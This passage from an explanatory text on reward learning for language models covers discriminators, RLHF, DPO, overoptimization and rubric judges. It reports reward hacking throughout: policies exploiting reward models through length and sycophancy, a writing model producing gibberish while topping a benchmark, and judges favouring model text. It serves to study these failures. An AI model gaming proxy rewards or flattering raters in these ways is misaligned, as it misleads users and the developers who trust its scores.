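A discriminator learns whatever distinguishes the two authors most easily, which may have little to do with quality. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator the full text of the stories, it relied heavily on length. Story length swung up and down during training as the learner and the discriminator adjusted to each other, and the stories also won less often.

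The researchers fixed this by showing the discriminator only a description of each story. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences each. Long and short stories then have descriptions of about the same length, so the discriminator has to rely on something other than length. Training became steadier and the stories improved. The same approach could work for explanations of the medical test if the discriminator saw only a description of which numbers the text gives, in what order, and what it leaves out.

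Restricting what the discriminator sees could also help the block-stacking robot, which is slower than its teacher. A discriminator that sees speed favours a robot that always fails. If it sees only how the blocks end up, slow and fast stacks look the same, and the robot does best by succeeding 95% of the time, as the person does. But somebody has to decide that speed doesn't matter, just as whoever wrote the instructions for describing stories decided which qualities of a story the learner should match.

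*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) extends this approach by limiting the discriminator to a few named properties of the text. Developers can then see what the discriminator rewards, much as Abbeel and Ng could read the weights of their driving features. According to the paper, a learner can still over-optimize such a reward.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) change the examples instead. They argue that a discriminator learns mainly about style if all its good examples come from the expert and all its bad ones from the learner. They therefore add the learner's work to the good examples whenever it reaches the expert's final answer, and they add copies of the expert's work with mistakes inserted to the bad examples. For the medical test, the good examples would include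 the learner's explanations that arrive at 9%, and the bad ones would include a doctor's explanation altered to divide by the wrong total.

This method outperformed fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and task. On school mathematics problems, one model got 85.8% right, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning. But the method needs final answers that a program can compare, and an explanation can be unclear even when its final answer is correct.

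### The player who is missing

All these experiments have an Arthur and an Eva but no Hugh. The work of the poets, programmers and Reddit writers was finished before training started, as were the answers from GPT-5 and o4-mini, and nobody changed any of it to suit the learner. If the discriminator finds a difference that the learner cannot remove, there is no demonstrator to remove it by changing the demonstrations.

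The researchers instead make the discriminator less able to exploit such differences. VARL hides some of the differences and stops updating its discriminator whenever the discriminator identifies more than 80% of the learner's latest outputs correctly. RARO lets its discriminator declare a tie. Fanconi and colleagues come closest to supplying a Hugh. They add the learner's correct work to the good examples, which has much the same effect as an expert who sometimes writes exactly as the learner does, though they leave the expert's own texts unchanged.

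No published experiment appears to have tested the missing step, in which people learn how a discriminator identifies them and revise their demonstrations accordingly. The adaptive teachers in robotics were programs with a formal test of success. A trial with the medical explanation could compare a learner trained on doctors' original texts with one trained on texts the doctors kept revising in response to the discriminator. Patients could then judge whether the second learner explained the result better, and whether the revisions made the doctors' own explanations worse.

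RARO's critic might make such a trial easier, because it writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and a doctor could read that reasoning. But Cai and colleagues caution that a stable set of criteria is hard to extract from it, and that the critic may choose very different answers at different points in training. So by the time a doctor had removed one telltale habit, the critic might be relying on another.

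## Learning from human comparisons of quality

A discriminator rewards the learner for resembling a demonstrator, even if the resemblance doesn't make the work better. Developers can also ask about quality directly, by showing people two attempts and asking which is better. But reinforcement learning produces far more attempts than people could read, so developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices and use it to score the rest. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

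It usually has four steps:

1. A model that can already do the task after a fashion, usually through fine-tuning on demonstrations, writes several outputs for each request.
2. Raters see the outputs in pairs and choose the better one in each pair.
3. The developers train a reward model on these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model without moving too far from the starting model.

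The developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process.

### From choices to scores

The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a request $x$ and an output $y$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts two such scores into a prediction about a rater's choice:

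$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, as with chess ratings, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over the choices raters made.

Suppose explanation A of the medical test counts people out of 1,000 and explanation B gives Bayes' rule and the percentages. Ten novices read both, and seven choose A. The best-fitting difference between the two scores is $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85, which predicts that 70% of novices will choose A. It gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for equal scores. A difference of 3 would raise the loss to 0.95 because it predicts that 95% of novices will choose A.

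A reward model trained on only two texts just reproduces the raters' vote between them. It becomes useful once it has been trained on thousands of pairs and can score explanations of other tests without raters having to see them.

### Training the policy on the scores

The policy's reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

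Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model. The policy that earns the highest average reward multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends on its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Say the starting model writes A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and A scores 0.85 while B scores 0. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy writes A 58% of the time. The penalty then subtracts 0.53 from A's score and adds 0.32 to B's, because the policy now writes B less often than the starting model did. Both end up with a reward of 0.32, so the policy gains nothing by changing further. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy writes A 99.9% of the time.

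A more recent method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), leaves out the separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula expresses the difference between two scores through the policy itself:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

Developers can put the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until the formula predicts the raters' choices. In the example, a policy that writes A 58% of the time implies a difference of 0.85, which matches seven votes out of ten.

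### A backflip and a Reddit summary

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that this approach could train neural networks with a reasonable amount of human time. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. For the simulated backflip, the researchers made all 900 choices themselves in less than an hour.

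The researchers also tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner. With 700 comparisons, the method did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as a learner trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, close to the $25 they spent on computing.

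"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Comparisons also worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks when a program gave the feedback without errors, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was reliably better.

The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the learner sometimes mastered only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Raters who keep making comparisons during training can mark such behaviour down when it appears.

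Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts. They started from language models fine-tuned on short summaries that the posts' writers had added, and collected about 65,000 comparisons in total. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, 43% of the time.

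A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Raters gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from a fine-tuned model of the same size. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, which raters tended to like. After an adjustment for length, the larger model's summaries still beat the human ones about 65% of the time.

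This is good evidence that a learner can surpass its demonstrations, but weaker evidence that comparisons are a better use of people's time. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written quickly, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues considered it too expensive to buy an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. With better demonstrations, copying alone can be enough, as Chakrabarty and colleagues found using the work of award-winning authors.

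### Comparisons in current training

Many developers now use verifiers where they can and comparisons for everything else. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without human preferences, because a program could check every task in its reinforcement learning data. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), training on preferences "shapes taste well and correctness poorly", and developers who train models to reason or act as agents often skip it.

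*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training process at Amazon. Mathematics and programming come early because their rewards are hard to game, and RLHF comes last because its reward is the easiest to game. The final stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative-writing tasks from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% achieved by the official release of the same base model.

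Training no longer always requires new human comparisons. *RRC* (2026) trains reward models on 40,500 existing comparisons in which people also wrote their reasons. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) automatically creates comparison pairs for writing tasks by dropping requirements from the instructions. For example, an explanation written for "a novice who dislikes formulas" should usually suit that request better than one written for an unspecified reader.

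Comparisons also help to check the final result. In a small blind test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of human raters preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original model's in 8.7%. Language models used as judges produced fewer ties.

### Why comparing can work better than demonstrating

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their case for learned rewards on the fact that judging work is often easier than producing it. They note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as producing it, but that judging is easier again if the answer comes with an explanation.

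Comparisons also direct training towards the differences that matter. Likelihood training penalises a learner for writing "roughly" where the doctor wrote "about", and may penalise it no more for writing 100 ill people where the doctor wrote 10. A competent rater ignores the change of wording but rejects the explanation with the wrong number. Comparisons also teach the learner to avoid the weaker explanations that likelihood training would teach it to copy.

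*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model first usually works better in practice than training a policy directly on the comparisons. A reward model gets all its information about raters from their comparisons, so it cannot add information to them. The paper proves that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy.

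To find out why, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts in both ways, using the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm. In the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and the longer route won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

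Swamy and colleagues attribute this to judging being simpler than writing. "Prefer explanations that count people" is an easy rule to learn from examples, while writing such an explanation requires putting the right numbers in the right order. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, training can be limited to policies that score well under it. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as large ones did. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage made almost no difference, so extra practice does not seem to explain the result.

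The researchers also predicted that the longer route's advantage would disappear if judging were no easier than writing. They tried two-word summaries, which are very easy to write, and the longer route gained only about 1 percentage point. Then they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human one. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The longer route gained nothing in this test.

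Both predictions could have failed, so the results are fairly strong support for the explanation, at least for summaries. The experiments show that learning to judge can be easier than learning to write. But all the policies learned from comparisons, so the experiments don't show how many good demonstrations would teach a model as much as one comparison.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

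A reward model is a proxy for the raters, and a policy can be optimised too far against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the scores the gold model gave them.

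Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ outputs and the proxy picks one, it followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The starting model scores 0. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon it starts to fall. The table shows the first formula with made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

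| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

More than half of the improvement has occurred by the time the KL divergence reaches 1. The curve is almost flat near its peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, then falls until the policy is worse than the model it started from. The proxy's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

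The gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, choosing the best of 8 outputs gives a gold score of 0.86, the best of about 1,400 gives the maximum of 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gives 1.16.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to two causes, noise in the proxy and outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance as the true quality, only half of any apparent gain is real. This kind of noise never makes the true quality fall. The true quality can fall only when the policy produces unfamiliar outputs. For example, if the longer of two explanations was nearly always the better one in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving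 higher scores to longer texts, even when they are far too long for a novice to finish.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without making the curve higher, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

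Fresh comparisons should help more. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting the training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. In the table, one run to $d = 8$ scores 1.35, while four rounds of $d = 2$ would score 5.78. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and the real gain is probably smaller. Still, the formula is consistent with what Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong, and with Chi and colleagues' finding that a learner exploits a frozen discriminator but not one that keeps training.

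Stiennon and colleagues confirmed the basic pattern by optimising several policies against an early reward model and asking people to judge the summaries. With more optimisation, quality rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models.

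Leaving out the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality for DPO and similar methods, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them well. Correcting for response length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their simplified model, the improvement is at most about

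$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among the outputs, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that an output suits a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Extra optimisation is therefore useless once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising $K$ by only about 0.7.

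In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity increases by only 40% over that range. The pattern held even when the researchers made about a third of the labels wrong. But a large reward model again supplied the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing outputs instead of training a policy.

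A reward model's accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how useful it will be in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that in writing tasks, larger reward models produced better policies, even when the reward model was larger than the policy. Accuracy on familiar kinds of text did not by itself predict which reward models would produce good policies, and some partly trained reward models worked better than the finished versions.

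### What raters reward besides quality

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the choices, so it treats a choice made for a bad reason like any other. Length is the best-documented example of such a reason. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave the edited version a higher score. When the edit made the summary longer, the model scored it higher 89% of the time, the same rate at which human raters preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher 66% of the time, while the raters preferred it 76% of the time. The reward model therefore favored length more than the raters did.

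To separate length from quality, the researchers added the ratio of the two summaries' lengths to a model that predicted raters' choices from who had written each summary. Setting that term to zero gives an estimate of how often each writer would win at equal length. This correction can remove too much, because including the false alarms may make an explanation both longer and better.

Some apparent biases turn out to be reasonable. On news articles, raters preferred the article's first three sentences to the news site's published summary. This preference remained after the researchers corrected for length, so it was not just a fondness for longer text. In 20 cases where raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the published summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article.

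Familiarity can mislead both raters and reward models. In an earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues built on, raters favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original, and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. The smaller reward model in the later project had a similar weakness. Many of the Reddit posts asked for advice. When the researchers added a pointless "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories, this model scored the altered summaries higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger model usually did not.

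Raters may also choose answers that match what they already believe. Suppose Gigerenzer's gynaecologists had compared a correct explanation of the screening result with one that put the chance of cancer at 85%. If the 60% who already believed a figure of that size had chosen the wrong explanation and the rest had chosen the correct one, the reward model would have scored the wrong one higher by $\log(60/40)$, or 0.41. Reinforcement learning would then have made it more common. Adding more raters of the same kind would have made the estimate of this difference more precise without correcting the error.

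Flattery is a related problem, since a reader may choose an explanation because it praises their question, even if the question is confused. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists length and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the patterns that policies use to exploit reward models. A learner can do this without intending to mislead anyone. Even an unbiased choice shows only which explanation the reader liked better, and the reader may have learned more from the other one.

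### When competent raters disagree

Raters also differ for good reasons. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters carefully, and the raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, but the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. In one case, raters compared two summaries of a post by a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 and who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary conveyed her general situation but included a doubt she had not expressed. The second was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

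If four raters prefer the first summary and three prefer the second, the first scores higher by $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29. The same gap could come from seven raters who could hardly decide or from two groups with firm, opposite views. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, although they call for different responses. If the raters are merely unsure, either summary will do. But if half of all patients learn only from counts and the other half only from formulas, an explanation that uses counts and one that uses formulas will get equal scores, and the best policy would find out which one the patient needs.

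Training can also make a model favor one kind of answer almost every time when only a small majority prefers it. Suppose 60% of readers prefer an explanation that uses counts, 40% prefer one that uses Bayes' rule, and the starting model uses each half the time. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the best policy uses counts 98% of the time. Even though the reward model predicts the vote shares exactly, 40% of readers almost never get the explanation they prefer.

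Sometimes no set of scores fits the votes at all. Suppose three readers rank the explanations as follows:

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts | Bayes' rule | Smoke alarm |
| 2 | Bayes' rule | Smoke alarm | Counts |
| 3 | Smoke alarm | Counts | Bayes' rule |

Counts beat Bayes' rule by two votes to one, Bayes' rule beats the smoke alarm, and the smoke alarm beats counts. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each reader's are consistent, so the group fails the condition that Minsky set for a useful comparator. The Bradley–Terry formula can do no better than give all three the same score and predict an even split for every pair. Swamy and colleagues say that such cycles are common when raters are diverse, and suggest models that predict the outcome of each pair without scoring single outputs. Such a model would describe the votes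 correctly, but a developer would still have to decide whose preference should win.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing the single objective with many separate requirements, each with its own threshold. An output gets no extra credit for exceeding a threshold, so doing very well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. For instance, a developer could set one requirement that most readers who dislike formulas find the explanation acceptable, and another that most readers who want a formula do too. The proposal is mainly theoretical, and someone still has to choose the requirements and thresholds.

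## Scoring writing with rubrics and model judges

A comparison, like a single score, merges all the qualities of a text into one verdict. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities on a scale, from atomic ones, which test only whether the text does a particular thing. The judge is usually a language model, because training can require scores for hundreds of thousands of texts.

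### A perfect score for a confusing explanation

No program can check whether an explanation is clear, but a language model can answer narrower questions, such as whether the text gives the number of false alarms. The rubric below lists such questions for the medical test. Its weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which assigns one to each of four grades of importance.

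| Item | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that the chance of illness after a positive result is about 9% | Essential | 1.0 |
| Says how many healthy people get a false alarm | Essential | 1.0 |
| Counts people instead of relying on percentages alone | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions that a second test can settle the matter | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids technical terms such as "specificity" | Pitfall | 0.9 |

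A pitfall is a common mistake, and a text earns the weight by avoiding it. The reward is the share of the total weight that the text earns:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the text satisfies the item and 0 otherwise. If the rubric has a single item and a program checks it, this is ordinary training with a verifier.

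Here is a clear explanation:

> Imagine that 1,000 people take the test. Ten are ill, and the test finds 9 of them. The other 990 are healthy, but 89 of them get a false alarm. So 98 people test positive, and only 9 of them are ill, which is about 9%.

It doesn't mention a second test, so it earns 3.6 of the 3.9 points, or 0.92. Here is another explanation:

Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 990 are healthy. The test correctly flags 9 of the ill people and wrongly flags 89 of the healthy ones, so 98 people test positive. If you are one of them, the chance that you are ill is 9 out of 98, or about 9%. A second test can settle whether you are.

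The text scores 1 because every figure is correct and it satisfies all five items. But it divides by 98 without ever saying that 98 is the number of people who test positive. Reinforcement learning on this rubric would make the confusing text more likely and the clear one less likely.

If a developer added the item "a novice can follow the order of the steps", the judge would have to assess clarity directly, which is the difficulty the rubric was supposed to remove. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a requirement missing from the rubric earns no reward, a duplicated one counts twice, and a vague one leaves the score to the judge's interpretation.

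Their remedy is to build the rubric in stages. A language model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, merges them into 5 to 8, and then describes what a text looks like at each level of each quality. For the quality of an argument, the descriptions might cover whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the text explains the connection. The learner sees the rubric along with the request. In an evaluation that also used a model judge, a small model trained this way scored 0.097 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained with rubrics written in a single step.

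### Rubrics for medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical questions. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each question using a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe first dose is about 150. Its rubric has separate items for the formula, the recommended dose and the reason for giving only part of the full amount.

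The learner, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. The researchers compared two ways of combining the rubric items. The first had the judge check each item separately, then added up the results with the formula above. The second had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, but the formula makes it easier to see why an answer got its score.

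For a closer comparison, they trained models on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested the models on 1,000 others.

| Source of training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
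| Judge uses a rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics and reference answers both help. A judge with a rubric written without a reference answer did hardly better than a judge with a reference answer and no rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. The importance labels seem to matter little, since the score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them in a separate test.

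HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also scores answers with rubrics, and a learner trained on rubrics may only have become good at satisfying them. Results in science are less open to this objection because they come from multiple-choice questions, which have correct answers that a program can check. Training on rubrics improved accuracy on these questions by up to 7%, relative to training on a judge's unaided scores. However, accuracy on them doesn't measure whether people find the learner's writing clear.

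### A judge that compares two drafts

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, let the judge choose the criteria for each comparison. The judge receives a writing request and two responses. It lists the principles that matter for that request, critiques both responses, and then gives each a score between 0 and 10.

Jia and colleagues trained the judge on pairs of texts with known human preferences. Its reward was 1 for scoring the preferred text higher, less if the scores were under 2 points apart, and −1 for scoring the other text higher. They showed it pairs in both orders because language models often favour a text for its position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the first example critiques, scored the first text higher about 60% of the time.

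To train the writer, the program samples a group of responses to one request and picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares each of the others with it. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it does not. If the reference is so good or so bad that nearly all the others get the same reward, the program discards the request, because the writer would have little to learn from it. The reference always comes from the current version of the writer, so the standard rises as the writer improves.

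The researchers compared this with training the same model on an ordinary reward model. They tested both approaches on WritingBench, a public benchmark scored by a model, and on a private set scored by a reward model that agreed closely with human raters.

| Model | WritingBench | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained on an ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained on the pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |

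The model with the highest WritingBench score had begun to produce gibberish, and much of its output was unreadable. A developer who relied on WritingBench alone would have chosen the wrong model. Its responses were also about 45% longer than those of the model trained on the pairwise judge, and it used seven times as many words to explain how well it had met the request.

The human evidence is weaker, and it comes from a version that started from a fine-tuned model. On 166 requests, people preferred the model trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the one trained with the reward model 18 times, and saw no difference in the other 120.

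The pairwise judge agreed with human preferences less often than the reward model did, at 57.5% and 54.8% on two sets of Chinese writing, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the reward model. A judge's accuracy on ordinary texts is weak evidence of how it will evaluate the strange texts that a learner discovers during training. However, the two versions also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement.

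### Judges that prefer model text to expert text

The strongest evidence against simple model judges comes from *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), by researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. They removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from highly rated academic papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and judged the text. When asked which version was better, the judges chose the model's text over the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so order does not explain the result.

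Using a rubric made the scoring worse. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric from the rest of the paper, and judges who used the resulting rubrics scored the model's section higher every time.

The researchers found a likely cause in their first rubrics, which were long checklists of the claims, methods and results that a section should contain. Suppose a rubric for an introduction lists five facts from the paper. The expert mentions two and leaves the other three for later sections, where readers will expect them, while the model mentions all five. The expert scores 0.4 and the model scores 1, even if the judge is right about every item. The rubric therefore rewards fitting the whole paper into each section.

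The clear version of the medical explanation leaves out the 901 healthy people the test correctly cleared and the one ill person it missed, because a novice doesn't need these numbers to understand the result. A checklist drawn from the full breakdown would count both omissions as faults and again score the confusing version higher.

### How experts can agree with the same judges

Other studies report that experts usually agree with model judges. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, asked three experts to review rubric scores that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 had given to 100 pieces of writing. The experts agreed with the scores and the main reasons for them 90.3% of the time.

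This doesn't contradict FAIR's result, because the experts answered a different question. They saw the judge's verdict and decided whether it was reasonable, and it is easier to accept a verdict than to reach the same one independently. One model had written all 100 texts, so the study could not reveal a bias towards model writing. Many of the rubric items were also about whether a text included key information, and an expert can agree that it did but still prefer a shorter one.

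Agreement on scores is also weak evidence of agreement on rankings, which matters because reinforcement learning depends on the differences between scores. The three judges' average scores for general quality were between 7.05 and 7.35 out of 10. If two explanations both deserve about a 7, an expert may accept a 7 for each and still disagree with the judge about which is better.

Agreement is much lower when experts choose first. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters chose between paired story continuations. A judge trained for this task matched their choices on 68% of 500 test pairs. While preparing the training data, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge more than 4,000 pairs in both orders and kept only those where both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. About 1,400 pairs remained, roughly a third, compared with the quarter that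 independent random guesses would have left.

### Learning a rubric from expert writing

FAIR's remedy is RL-XAR, or reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It uses existing expert writing to correct the rubric, and needs no new human ratings:

1. Collect expert texts and split each into a context and a continuation. The current learner writes its own continuation of the same context.
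2. A model writes a rubric for each context, following a set of general instructions. A judge scores both continuations, and the average expert score minus the average learner score is the human-model gap.
3. Another model reads the instructions, the gap and the judge's reasons in the worst cases, then rewrites the instructions to widen the gap. After several rewrites, the program keeps the best version.
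4. Reinforcement learning trains the learner to score well on the new rubrics.
5. The process starts again with the improved learner, and ends when no new rubric can find a gap.

The researchers compare this to the adversarial training of a generator and a discriminator, except that the discriminator's standards are a page of readable criteria. They tell the model that rewrites the instructions to look for real differences in quality and to avoid "superficial tells", and they never give it the texts.

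The first test of steps 1 to 3 used sections from 13 papers, five of them held out to check the results. On those five, the gap between the experts' average score and the model's started at −4.2 on a 10-point scale, so the judge strongly favoured the model. The gap became positive at the fourth rewrite and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth. Over the rewrites, the experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

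In the best instructions, the most heavily weighted criterion is whether a section contains only what belongs in it. A single detail that belongs elsewhere, such as an exact result in an introduction, limits the score on that criterion to 5 out of 10.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, on three kinds of writing. The table gives its scores on the learned rubrics, with the human text set to 10. GPT-5.6 assigned these scores, but a different model was the judge during training.

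| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of academic papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuations of stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The researchers who designed the method also compared the trained and original models blind. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be chance, but the researchers knew what kind of writing the method rewards. They also compared the trained model only with the original, so the results don't show that it writes as well as an expert.

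The Wikipedia result was poor. The researchers mainly blame the judge used in training, which was too weak to distinguish well between human and model text. Even with the best rubrics, the gap in scores was only about 1 point for this task. Another reason may be that the learner received only the article's title and the section's heading, so training could only teach it to select well from facts it already knew.

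### If the human text is not better

RL-XAR assumes that the expert's text is better than the learner's in every pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary style suggests that this is often false. Their expert readers thought the human passage was better written in about 73% of choices when the models had only instructions, and in about 42% when the models were fine-tuned on the author's books.

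Suppose one rubric measures quality perfectly and always gives the better text 2 points more. If the human text is better in 73% of pairs, the average gap is

$$2 \times (0.73 - 0.27) = 0.92$$

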